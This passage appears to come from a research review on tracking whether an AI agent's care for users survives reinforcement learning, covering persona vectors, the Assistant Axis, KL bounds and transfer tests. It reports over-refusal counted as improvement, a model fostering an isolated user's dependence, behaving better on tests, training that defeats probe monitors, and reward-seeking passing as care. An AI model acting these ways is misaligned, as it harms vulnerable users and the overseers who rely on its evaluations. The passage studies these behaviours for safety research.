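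Ha and colleagues also told the models to act as particular kinds of people. This changed the empathy scores considerably, but the three directions together accounted for only about 3% of the squared size of the change in activations. That is far more than the roughly 0.07% expected from three random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a persona prompt changes much besides empathy. Still, the projections onto these directions changed little while the scores changed a lot, so an agent could become less caring during reinforcement learning without much change along vectors like these.

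### The Assistant Axis

Another approach is to find a direction for the model's default character as a whole. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, with five prompts for each role and the same 240 questions for all of them. They averaged the activations for each role that a model played well enough, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The models' default replies lay close to the consultants' end.

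The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default replies minus the average of the role vectors. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities. For example, when prompted to be a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Steering base models towards the Assistant made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and as friendly or kind. This lends some support to the persona selection model.

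The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A coding agent might therefore shift when its user becomes very upset and shift back when the user asks the next technical question.

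Short coding chats may make models look more stable than they are. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models for changes in character during long agentic coding sessions and found substantial drift in some. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner.

How far a model drifts from the Assistant end of the axis is a moderately good predictor of harmful replies. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, measured where its answer fell on the axis, and then made a harmful request. Across 2,750 combinations of role and question, answers further from the Assistant end were followed by more harmful replies, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The direction of drift also mattered, since Qwen complied with more harmful requests as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles were about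 equally far from the Assistant.

In one conversation, as a simulated user withdrew from other people, Qwen's activations drifted away from the Assistant end of the axis. Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever", and did not encourage the user to talk to anyone else. A judge scoring only tone might have rated this warmth highly, though it worked against the user's interests. When the researchers stopped the activations from falling below their typical level on the axis, Qwen remained supportive but suggested contact with other people. The same method cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% with little or no loss of ability.

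The axis is less suited to tracking whether a model stays caring during training. Lu and colleagues studied finished models without reasoning training, and did not track the axis through reinforcement learning. The Assistant end also corresponds to different traits in different models. Llama's default replies were most similar to traits such as patient and supportive, and Gemma's to calm and methodical. A model could become colder during reinforcement learning while staying at the Assistant end.

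### Random vectors and confounds

Pushing a model's activations hard in any direction may change its replies, so a steering effect needs a control. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their vectors with random vectors of the same length and with vectors rebuilt from the same continuations after randomly swapping the labels that marked which ones showed the trait. Both controls had effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no such controls, so some of their smaller gains could come from disturbing the activations in general.

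Detection needs random controls too. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports a direction that separated empathic from unempathic text perfectly, scoring 1 on a measure where chance is 0.5. A hundred random directions averaged 0.50, but their standard deviation was 0.24. If their scores were roughly normally distributed, about one in six would have been above 0.74. A high score on a test like this could therefore be luck, and one or two random directions would be too few to reveal it.

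Neither control rules out a confound, because swapping the labels also destroys the signal from anything that accompanies the trait. A general tendency to agree is a likely confound for care. Consoling replies often begin by accepting what the user has said, so a vector built from them may partly represent agreement. Validating someone's emotions even counts as a form of sycophancy in ELEPHANT, the benchmark that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to classify sycophantic replies. If the researcher then asked a model steered with this vector whether it cared about users, a general readiness to say yes, like that of some of Zhong's models, would look like care.

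A better set of examples would separate care from agreement. For example, the thesis writer might insist on saving more files to the damaged disk, and both the caring and the indifferent replies would tell them not to. The researcher could also steer the model with the care vector on factual questions unrelated to feelings, half of which have "no" as the right answer. If steering makes the model answer "yes" more often, the vector also represents agreement.

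Related traits can interfere in a similar way. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, and steering towards nervousness made replies somewhat more careless. Ha and colleagues tried removing the part of each empathy vector it shared with the other two. Doing the same with care and sycophancy would reduce the confound, but might also remove some of the care.

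### Fixed or refitted directions

A researcher tracking a trait through reinforcement learning can use the vector from the SFT checkpoint throughout, or build a new one at every checkpoint. A fixed vector measures every checkpoint the same way, but projections onto it can fall when only the model's representation of the trait has changed. That change in representation is the transmission term in the Price equation. Where freezing layers is impractical, Soubki and colleagues suggest checking or recalibrating the measurement across checkpoints.

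In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), scores along a fixed direction fell for both harmful and harmless replies during fine-tuning, until the detector flagged no harmful ones. The two kinds could still be separated, but the directions that the researchers kept updating to do so rotated by up to about 90 degrees. The training deliberately used the detectors' scores, so ordinary reinforcement learning may cause less movement. Even so, the failure is a reason to track the gap between the scores of caring and indifferent replies instead of relying on a fixed cut-off.

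Refitting a trait vector can change it even when the model stays the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built evil vectors from one Olmo checkpoint using character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosines between these vectors were all below 0.5, although each vector also steered the model in the other formats. Vectors built for the same trait with different judges were much more alike, with cosines of at least 0.93. Before attributing a low cosine to training, a researcher should therefore build several vectors at one checkpoint from different prompts and see how much they differ.

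Different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix describing how sensitive the output is to each activation. If a nonzero vector u has no effect on the output, so that Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, for this approximation, that infinitely many vectors steer the model equally well whenever such a u exists. Two checkpoints' vectors can therefore have a low cosine similarity because they differ in components that don't affect the output.

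High similarity can also mislead. When Zhou and colleagues compared how training had scaled persona effects under different prompt wordings, the patterns correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. After they subtracted the average that all the effects shared, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Persona vectors could also share a component, so if the trait has survived training, a care vector should resemble its later version more than it resembles a later vector for another trait, such as humour.

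Stored text helps to separate a change in representation from a change in behaviour. The researcher saves a set of caring and indifferent replies from the SFT checkpoint and runs them through each later checkpoint. If the gap between the caring and indifferent replies along the original vector stays the same, that vector still distinguishes them, and a fall in the projection of the agent's new replies probably reflects a change in what it writes. If the gap closes but refitting the vector to the stored replies restores it, the model now represents the difference along another direction.

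Refitting the vector to newly generated examples would be riskier. After reinforcement learning, an agent told to be caring might produce only a stock apology, and a lenient judge might accept it as caring. The new vector would then represent the apology, and the agent's projection onto it could stay high even after the agent had lost its concern for the user.

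## What does distance from the base model show?

Distance measures compare a checkpoint with an earlier one, either the base model or the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began, and quantify how much the model has changed overall. They don't require choosing a trait, whereas trait scores and persona vectors can only detect changes in traits that a researcher has thought to measure.

### KL divergence

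The most common distance measure is KL divergence, which compares two models' output probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a reply, the earlier model gives each possible next token v a probability of q(v), and the later model gives it p(v). The KL divergence at that token is:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. KL, measured in nats, is 0 if the models agree exactly and grows as they diverge.

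The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The reverse KL for whole replies is therefore the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over the replies that the later model writes. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, 300-token replies have a KL of 3 nats. Forward KL averages over the earlier model's replies instead, and the two are close when the models are similar.

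The drift penalty in reinforcement learning usually uses reverse KL. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the usual objective, which training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

The penalty discourages distance but doesn't cap it, because the model can keep moving away as long as the reward outweighs the penalty. Some runs have no penalty at all. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that rewarding only correct final answers sets no limit on how far a model can drift from human language.

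The KL in a training log may also differ from the distance a researcher wants to measure. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run in which the reference model was periodically replaced, so the KL penalty did not measure distance from a fixed starting point.

### How much can a trait change at a given distance?

A small enough KL limits how much any trait can have changed. Take any set of replies, such as all the warm ones, and compare the probabilities that the two models give it. The largest gap for any possible set is the total variation distance. The average of a trait score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than this. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so the trait level T obeys:

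|T_new − T_old| ≤ √(KL/2)

At 0.02 nats the limit is √0.01, or 0.1, so the share of consoling replies can have risen or fallen by at most 10 percentage points. The limit is 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, which allows any change.

Taking the starting level into account helps a little. A model loses a trait completely with the least KL by dropping every reply that shows it and scaling up the others in proportion. If a share π of replies showed the trait, each remaining reply becomes 1/(1 − π) times as likely, and the KL is ln(1/(1 − π)). That is 0.69 nats for an agent that consoled users half the time and 3.0 nats for one that did so 95% of the time. A KL of 2 nats would therefore rule out a fall from 95% to zero, but not a fall to about 18%.

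These limits hold only for the prompts on which the researcher measured KL. A tiny KL on coding problems, for example, does not limit how the agent treats the thesis writer. The KL is also an estimate, because summing over every possible reply is infeasible, and a noisy estimate gives an unreliable limit. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers an estimator that is provably never noisier than the standard one.

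### Distances in recent training runs

Most useful training seems to move a model too far for Pinsker's inequality to help. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes mild drift in a model trained with DPO, whose average KL was 0.022 nats per token at an early checkpoint and 0.082 at the end. At 0.082 nats per token, a reply reaches 2 nats after about 25 tokens, or a sentence or two. This estimate is rough because the study measured KL on fixed correct answers rather than on the model's own replies.

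The values for reinforcement learning look similar. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on school mathematics, but stayed near 0.0002 in runs whose learning rate was too low to change the model much. If these are averages per token, the KL for a 300-token reply would be about 25 nats in the successful run and 0.06 nats in the others. Pinsker's limit would then be 17 points for the models that hardly changed, and the model that learned would have no limit. If they are totals for whole replies, the limit for the successful run would be about 20 points, which would still allow a large loss of warmth.

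Reasoning models write much longer replies, and *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) points out that modest differences per token can add up to a large divergence over a long reply. The average KL would have to be below 0.000004 nats per token to guarantee a change of no more than 10 percentage points over 5,000 tokens.

Keeping each update small doesn't solve the problem. *LoGRA* (2026) describes a training method that limits the KL divergence of each update, to 0.00015 nats in one version. Even if that limit applies to a whole reply, a trait could change by up to 0.9 points per update. These possible changes add up, so after about 116 updates the limit would no longer rule out any amount of change in the trait, and the experiment ran for at least 800.

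### The same distance in either direction

KL also doesn't show which way a trait has moved. If a model that is warm in half its replies becomes warm in 60%, and nothing else changes, the KL is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.020 nats. If it becomes warm in only 40%, the two terms swap places and the KL is again 0.020 nats.

If w is the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, reverse KL equals E[w ln w]. This depends on how much each reply's probability changed but not on the trait score s, so it can't show whether the trait became stronger or weaker. The Price equation's selection term, which Soubki and colleagues use, includes s, so its sign shows whether selection raised or lowered the average score.

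A KL penalty also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning and found that a stronger penalty generally reduced both kinds of change in alignment. Such a penalty would therefore help an agent keep its original character, whether kind or cold.

Researchers can partly tell which direction training moved a model by checking whether each token became more or less likely. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) subtracts the base model's log-probability for each token from the trained model's. Across three pairs of models, the differences had a positive tail on text written by the trained model and a negative tail on text written by the base model. The distribution of KL divergence looked almost the same whichever model had written the text.

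The same subtraction could help to track care. A researcher could take stored caring and indifferent replies to the same message and add up the differences over each reply. If the caring reply's total falls by 1 nat relative to the indifferent reply's, the odds of the model writing the caring reply rather than the indifferent one have fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

### Does distance predict forgetting?

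Even without a guarantee, distance might predict how much a model loses in practice. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, varying the training settings. They used either SFT or GRPO with a simple reward for success and no KL penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods and coding. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their benchmark scores barely changed. SFT models that reached similar scores on the new task got substantially worse on the benchmarks.

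A curve fitted to forward KL on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in this forgetting among the language models. It accounted for 96% in a toy version, where a small network that could recognise digits and clothing learned to classify digits as odd or even.

In the toy version, any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the researchers could work out which set of correct labels would change the network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests reinforcement learning's advantage comes from staying close to the original model. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, whereas the SFT examples for mathematics and chemistry came from other models.

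The theory behind the result also shows why staying close doesn't guarantee that a trait survives. Under some simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the successful policy closest to the starting model. If the model can represent any distribution, that policy drops the failing replies and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions. In the earlier example from *PerMix-RLVR*, this policy gives warm replies 44% of the time, down from half, so the model loses some warmth even though training moved it as little as it could.

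Other studies complicate the link between KL and forgetting:

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that SFT forgets more, but its simplified model gives the opposite result when the starting distribution has a single peak.
- *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that forgetting under SFT depends on how well the teacher matches the student. Examples from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, which even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on one difficult science test.
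- Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model trained by reinforcement learning had a larger KL from the starting model than an SFT version, yet forgot less. It also kept more of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model had used for chemistry questions, at 72.5% compared with 59.0%.

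The last result doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one, and describe running reinforcement learning after SFT rather than in place of it. They also studied only one small model. Still, their result shows that a larger KL doesn't always mean more forgetting. Neither study measured warmth or concern.

### Changes at a few tokens

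A total KL doesn't show where in a reply the models differ. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. More recent work on reinforcement learning finds large changes both at the start and at scattered later points.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The two models' probabilities were nearly identical at over 98% of tokens with one training recipe, and at over 83% with a less restrictive one. SFT changed the probabilities at many more tokens.

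To test whether the few large differences mattered, the team had the base model write solutions to competition problems but let the trained model choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. With the more restrictive recipe, changing about 38 tokens per solution (4%) raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy back to 8%.

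A base model can sometimes match its RL-trained version when given only the opening that training made more likely. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that KL divergence between the two models peaked at the first two tokens. For Olmo 3, training raised the probability of one opening, a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", from 14% to 65%. Giving this opening to the 7-billion-parameter base model raised its score on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%, slightly above the trained model's 75%.

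The base model was also more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests when its reply began with "I'm sorry". When its reply began with "Okay,", it refused less often and gave more harmful replies.

The change in Olmo's opening accounts for at least 0.68 nats, but over a 5,000-token solution this adds only about 0.0001 to the per-token average. The average can therefore be small even when the change affects the whole reply. One could test for this in the thesis writer's agent by having the SFT checkpoint write the first few tokens and the later checkpoint continue. If the consolation returned, that would suggest that training mainly changed how the agent begins and left its ability to console largely intact.

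### Distance in weights and activations

Distances inside the network are harder to interpret. In the toy experiment in *RL's Razor*, different measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and activation distances accounted for 52% to 55%. Some measures of weight change also depend on the number format. Reinforcement learning appeared to leave many weights untouched only because the low-precision format rounded small updates away. With higher precision, those small updates were visible and performance was identical.

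Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how models arrange Wikipedia paragraphs in their activations, using a similarity score that is 1 when the arrangements match. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the original model, and SFT models scored 0.56. This suggests that reinforcement learning left general representations largely intact, but a model could represent Wikipedia paragraphs as before and still treat distressed users differently.

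The direction of an activation difference can be more informative than its size. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice or treating false claims about baking as true. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They used these differences to steer the fine-tuned model and also translated them into related words. For the model trained on risky advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments".

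An AI agent given this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without it did so for only 39%, even though it could test both models on 50 prompts instead of five.

Minder and colleagues warn against assuming that other training would leave such clear traces. The signal seems to come from overfitting to examples that all share a theme. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text made the agents fail on average, and broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. Reinforcement learning on varied tasks may also leave no obvious theme in the activations, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model's concern had survived. For the same reason, a method that detects a loss of concern in a model narrowly trained to be callous may miss the same loss after ordinary training.

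### Choosing where to look

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends comparing training runs by measuring forward KL on a fixed set of neutral texts. It advises comparing runs only at the same training step and treating a higher value as a sign of more change, not of better or worse performance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a very large value can also indicate a bug or a broken model.

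To track a trait, a researcher would also measure the total KL per reply on the trait's own test prompts. If the total is 0.005 nats, the trait level on those prompts can't have changed by more than 5 points. If it is 20 nats, the researcher can rank the prompts by distance and start with the ones that changed most. A jump on messages from distressed users would be a good reason to read those replies closely, but the researcher would need a trait score to tell whether the agent had become colder or kinder.

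## Does the trait hold in new formats and under pressure?

Surface imitation depends on cues from the setting where the model learned it. If the thesis writer's agent has only learned to apologise at the word "crying", it should stop apologising when the same despair appears in a bug report, or when the agent is writing an email through a tool instead of replying in chat. The habit should also be fairly easy to remove, since an instruction or a little more training only has to break one association. If a trait carries over to new formats and survives attempts to remove it, that is evidence of something more general than imitation.

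A trait can generalise very widely and still depend on expected reward rather than on caring. An agent that had learned that graders reward kindness could be kind in emails and bug reports, and could resist a hostile prompt, for as long as it suspected it was being scored. Tests of transfer and resistance can therefore provide evidence against narrow imitation, but they can't rule out reward-seeking.

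### Characters trained for chat

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open method for giving a model a character. They trained three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on eleven characters, including sarcastic, malicious and "loving" characters, the last of which validates feelings and offers kind support.

Each character starts as a constitution of about ten first-person statements. In the first stage, distillation, a larger model reads the constitution and answers prompts in character, while the small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the small model to favour the larger model's replies over its own. In the second stage, the small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and is then trained on this text with supervised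 fine-tuning.

The effects went beyond the statements in the constitution. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly offered the models two traits from a list of about 150, told them to adopt one without naming it, and had a judge guess which one they had chosen. Training on the loving constitution made the models favour gentle traits and avoid opposing ones such as arrogance. The correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before this training to 0.87 after it.

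To test whether the characters were more than role-play, the researchers added instructions to the prompts, such as telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A separate classifier predicted which of the eleven characters had written each reply. When a character came only from a system prompt, the model often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. The trained characters withstood these instructions best on average.

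In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The bland first reply pulls the trained model back towards its old manner. The researchers measured the classifier's success with an F1 score, which is 1 if it identifies every character correctly and about 0.09 if it guesses. After distillation alone, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After both stages, they were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. Lambert (2025), one of the researchers, adds in *Opening the black box of character training* that Qwen's existing personality is more rigid and harder to edit. How well a new character holds up therefore depends partly on how firmly the old one was fixed.

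The classifier detects a model's manner, which is mostly what the recipe changes. When a user asked where to buy steroids, all the Llama versions declined but worded their refusals differently. A loving tone is robust if it persists after the model is told to stop playing a role, but the test doesn't show that the model would do anything differently for the user.

### The same characters in an email task

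In 2026, researchers tested ten of these characters in a different format. They gave each model a task from a user and a long system prompt describing its tools. The model then issued tool commands and received simulated results until it sent an email. The researchers ran the body of the email through the same classifier.

In ordinary chat, the classifier scored 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. On the emails, its scores for the three models ranged from 0.29 to 0.55. Training still had some effect on the emails, because those of the original models scored close to chance and those of the distilled versions scored 0.18 to 0.26. But much of the character that was obvious in chat was gone from the emails, or at least undetectable.

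A short email gives a classifier less to detect, and this classifier was trained on chat replies. The models were also writing on a user's behalf, so a humorous assistant might reasonably leave out jokes. A follow-up partly addressed these concerns by removing the tools and asking the models only to draft the email. Most of the gap came from the tool-use set-up and a smaller part from the email format. Brevity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, unless the models also wrote shorter emails when they had tools.

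These characters were trained with DPO and supervised fine-tuning, with no outcome-based reinforcement learning afterward. The result shows that a character learned from chat examples can fade in agentic work, where much reinforcement learning now takes place. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would weaken the character further. The chat examples themselves may partly explain the fading. Anthropic reports that simple additions to Claude's training data, such as definitions of tools the model never used, consistently improved its results. One plausible reason is that the additions made the examples look more like agentic work.

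A better test would score what the agent does as well as what it writes. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives an agent a detailed persona and an everyday task that never mentions the trait under test. It then checks whether the trait held in the agent's choices, messages, web actions and saved files. The personas come from prompts, but the method would also suit traits instilled by training.

### How much transfer to expect

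A lower score in a new format is hard to interpret without knowing how large a drop is normal. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that could help. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on others. The two rates followed a straight line after a standard transformation:

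Φ⁻¹(new rate) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(trained rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β shows how strongly the behaviour transfers. For a given pair of subjects, results from different models and training settings fell close to the same line. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were more accurate for flattery (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) than for unsafe advice (0.67).

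Mukherjee and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning and changes of subject, so nobody knows whether the line holds for changes of format during reinforcement learning. If it does, it would help distinguish a trait that has weakened overall from one that has also become more tied to a particular format. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 when predicting consolation in email from consolation in chat. An agent that consoles users in 90% of chats should do so in about 61% of emails, and one that has fallen to 80% in chat should do so in about 50%. If the later checkpoint actually consoles users in 35% of emails, its concern has both weakened and become more tied to chat.

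The slope could change for a reason unrelated to the test, such as which layers were trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three of a model's last layers, unsafe advice spread less to other subjects than when they trained only three of its first layers. Flattery spread almost completely in both cases.

The result also depends on which new format is tested. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined three ways of stopping narrow bad training from spreading: diluting it with harmless data, following it with training in good behaviour, and using training prompts that ask for the bad behaviour. All three reduced or eliminated misalignment on the usual test questions, but it came back when the researchers changed those questions to resemble the original training data. The same might happen with MacDiarmid's result, where describing cheating as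 acceptable had seemed to contain the damage.

A model can therefore pass in many unfamiliar formats and fail in the one that looks like its training. The first place to look for lost concern in a coding agent is a repository with failing tests and a distressed user, rather than another kind of friendly conversation. Good behaviour can also be limited to situations that resemble the training. In OpenAI's midtraining study, the advantage of stories about good AIs faded on tests unlike those stories.

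### Rewarding good traits directly

In the fullest test of transfer after reinforcement learning, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown). Their summary also lists concern for human welfare among the traits. The nearest entry in the paper's full list is "human-protective helpfulness", which means solving a task in ways that preserve people's safety and dignity. Another trait, "situational attunement", means reading a user's real state and giving help they can use right now, which is close to what the thesis writer needs.

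A language model wrote the training conversations. Each covered one trait and one of twelve subject areas, and included competing interests or uncertain facts to make good behaviour difficult. Each also had a rubric describing what a good reply should do. These conversations made up 5% of the training mix, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computing power, but was trained only on the standard data.

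On new conversations of the same kind, the average trait score was 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. This average covers only seven of the fifteen traits and excludes human-protective helpfulness and situational attunement, so the study rewarded something like care but did not report a direct score for it.

The researchers then ran 53 other evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice, with different formats and graders. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

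Overlap between the training conversations and the evaluations doesn't easily explain the gains. One version of the model received only health conversations as its 5%, yet it beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, it scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. Another version had no health or science conversations in its 5% and still improved on health and mental health.

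The reward mattered more than the conversations, as the selection account predicts. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following, scores improved significantly on none of ten representative evaluations, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. On the test of whether the model encourages emotional dependence, they rose from 7% to 40%. Turning away a lonely user may avoid dependence without being especially caring. But the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that both models answered.

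The model might also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used real usage data from OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of those, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The model may behave better when a prompt looks artificial, or these evaluations may have left less room to improve.

The breadth of the gains also doesn't show that a single good character is getting stronger. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, the average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. That is higher than chance, but far too low to infer a model's concern for a distressed user from its honesty about code.

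### Hostile prompts and harmful training

To apply pressure, the researchers told the models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance. The baseline model's average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A second hostile persona, designed to bring out forbidden replies about mental health, lowered the baseline's score by 0.211 and the trait-trained model's by 0.032.

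The researchers tested whether the trait-trained model had become worse at following instructions in general, which would produce the same pattern. A prompt asking for careful, safety-conscious medical advice helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model was resisting harmful personas in particular. But both hostile prompts concerned health, one of its training subjects, so they are weaker evidence of resistance on other subjects.

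Character training without reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested loving, sarcastic and malicious versions of Qwen with each of the three constitutions as a prompt, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the training and how much from the prompt. The prompt accounted for 4.8% of the variation on the scale for loving behaviour and 57.4% on the scale for malice, and a loving prompt undid most of the malicious model's behaviour. Trained kindness may therefore be harder to override than trained malice, but Qwen had already had safety training before it acquired any of these characters, which could have made malice easier to undo.

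Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to train the good behaviour away, by fine-tuning models on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. Scores fell by these amounts:

| Evaluation | Model with no RL | Model with beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

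Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model trained on beneficial traits. The experiment does not isolate the effect of trait training, because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might entrench good behaviour in this way. Fine-tuning the compute-matched baseline on the same bad advice would show how much the traits contributed.

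There is some reason to suspect that character training makes models harder to change, whichever trait it teaches. Researchers fine-tuned the Qwen versions from Open Character Training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice, then asked unrelated questions. The original Qwen gave seriously misaligned answers 7.0% of the time. All eleven trained characters did so less often, and the humorous one had the lowest rate, at 4.4%. Humour has no obvious connection with safety, so the extra training itself may be responsible, but the experiment had no control with neutral training to test this. The result also didn't fully hold in Llama, where training for sarcasm made the model much more vulnerable.

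### Resistance from checkpoint to checkpoint

These experiments compare one model's resistance with another's. Repeating them at successive checkpoints would add a curve for each checkpoint, showing how much pressure it takes to remove the trait. The pressure could be harmful fine-tuning examples, increasingly insistent instructions to be cold, or steering away from a care vector. Long emotional conversations also apply some pressure, as the drift along the Assistant Axis showed.

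Suppose, purely for illustration, that the thesis writer's agent consoles users in 90% of replies both before and after reinforcement learning. A researcher makes copies of each checkpoint and fine-tunes them on different numbers of indifferent replies:

| Indifferent examples | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 90% | 88% | 84% | 70% | 45% |
| After RL | 90% | 71% | 45% | 22% | 9% |

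Default warmth is the same before and after reinforcement learning, so an ordinary plot of the trait level would be flat. But halving the warmth takes 400 examples before reinforcement learning and only 100 after it. The trait has become much easier to remove, and a further round of training that slightly favoured curt replies might remove it. The curve of warmth against number of examples is especially useful when the default score is near its ceiling.

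The difference could still have nothing to do with warmth, because reinforcement learning may have made the agent quicker to learn from any examples. The researcher can check by teaching both checkpoints a harmless new habit, such as ending every reply with a proverb. If the later checkpoint also learns this habit from a quarter as many examples, it is easier to retrain in general. If both learn it at the same rate, the loss of resistance is specific to warmth. Tests that apply pressure through prompts need a similar control, equivalent to OpenAI's helpful medical persona, because an agent that follows "be cold" more readily than before may also follow "be kind" more readily.

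## Does the model act on the trait or on what it believes is rewarded?

The thesis writer's agent could pass every test described so far and still console users only because it expects a grader to approve. This is an identification problem because reward-seeking and real care fit the data equally well as long as the grader rewards concern. Only a situation where they predict different behaviour can separate them.

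In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Its answers looked right on X-rays like those in its training data. Testing what such a classifier has learned requires X-rays where the hospital and the signs of disease point to different diagnoses.

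### Seeking reward and hacking it

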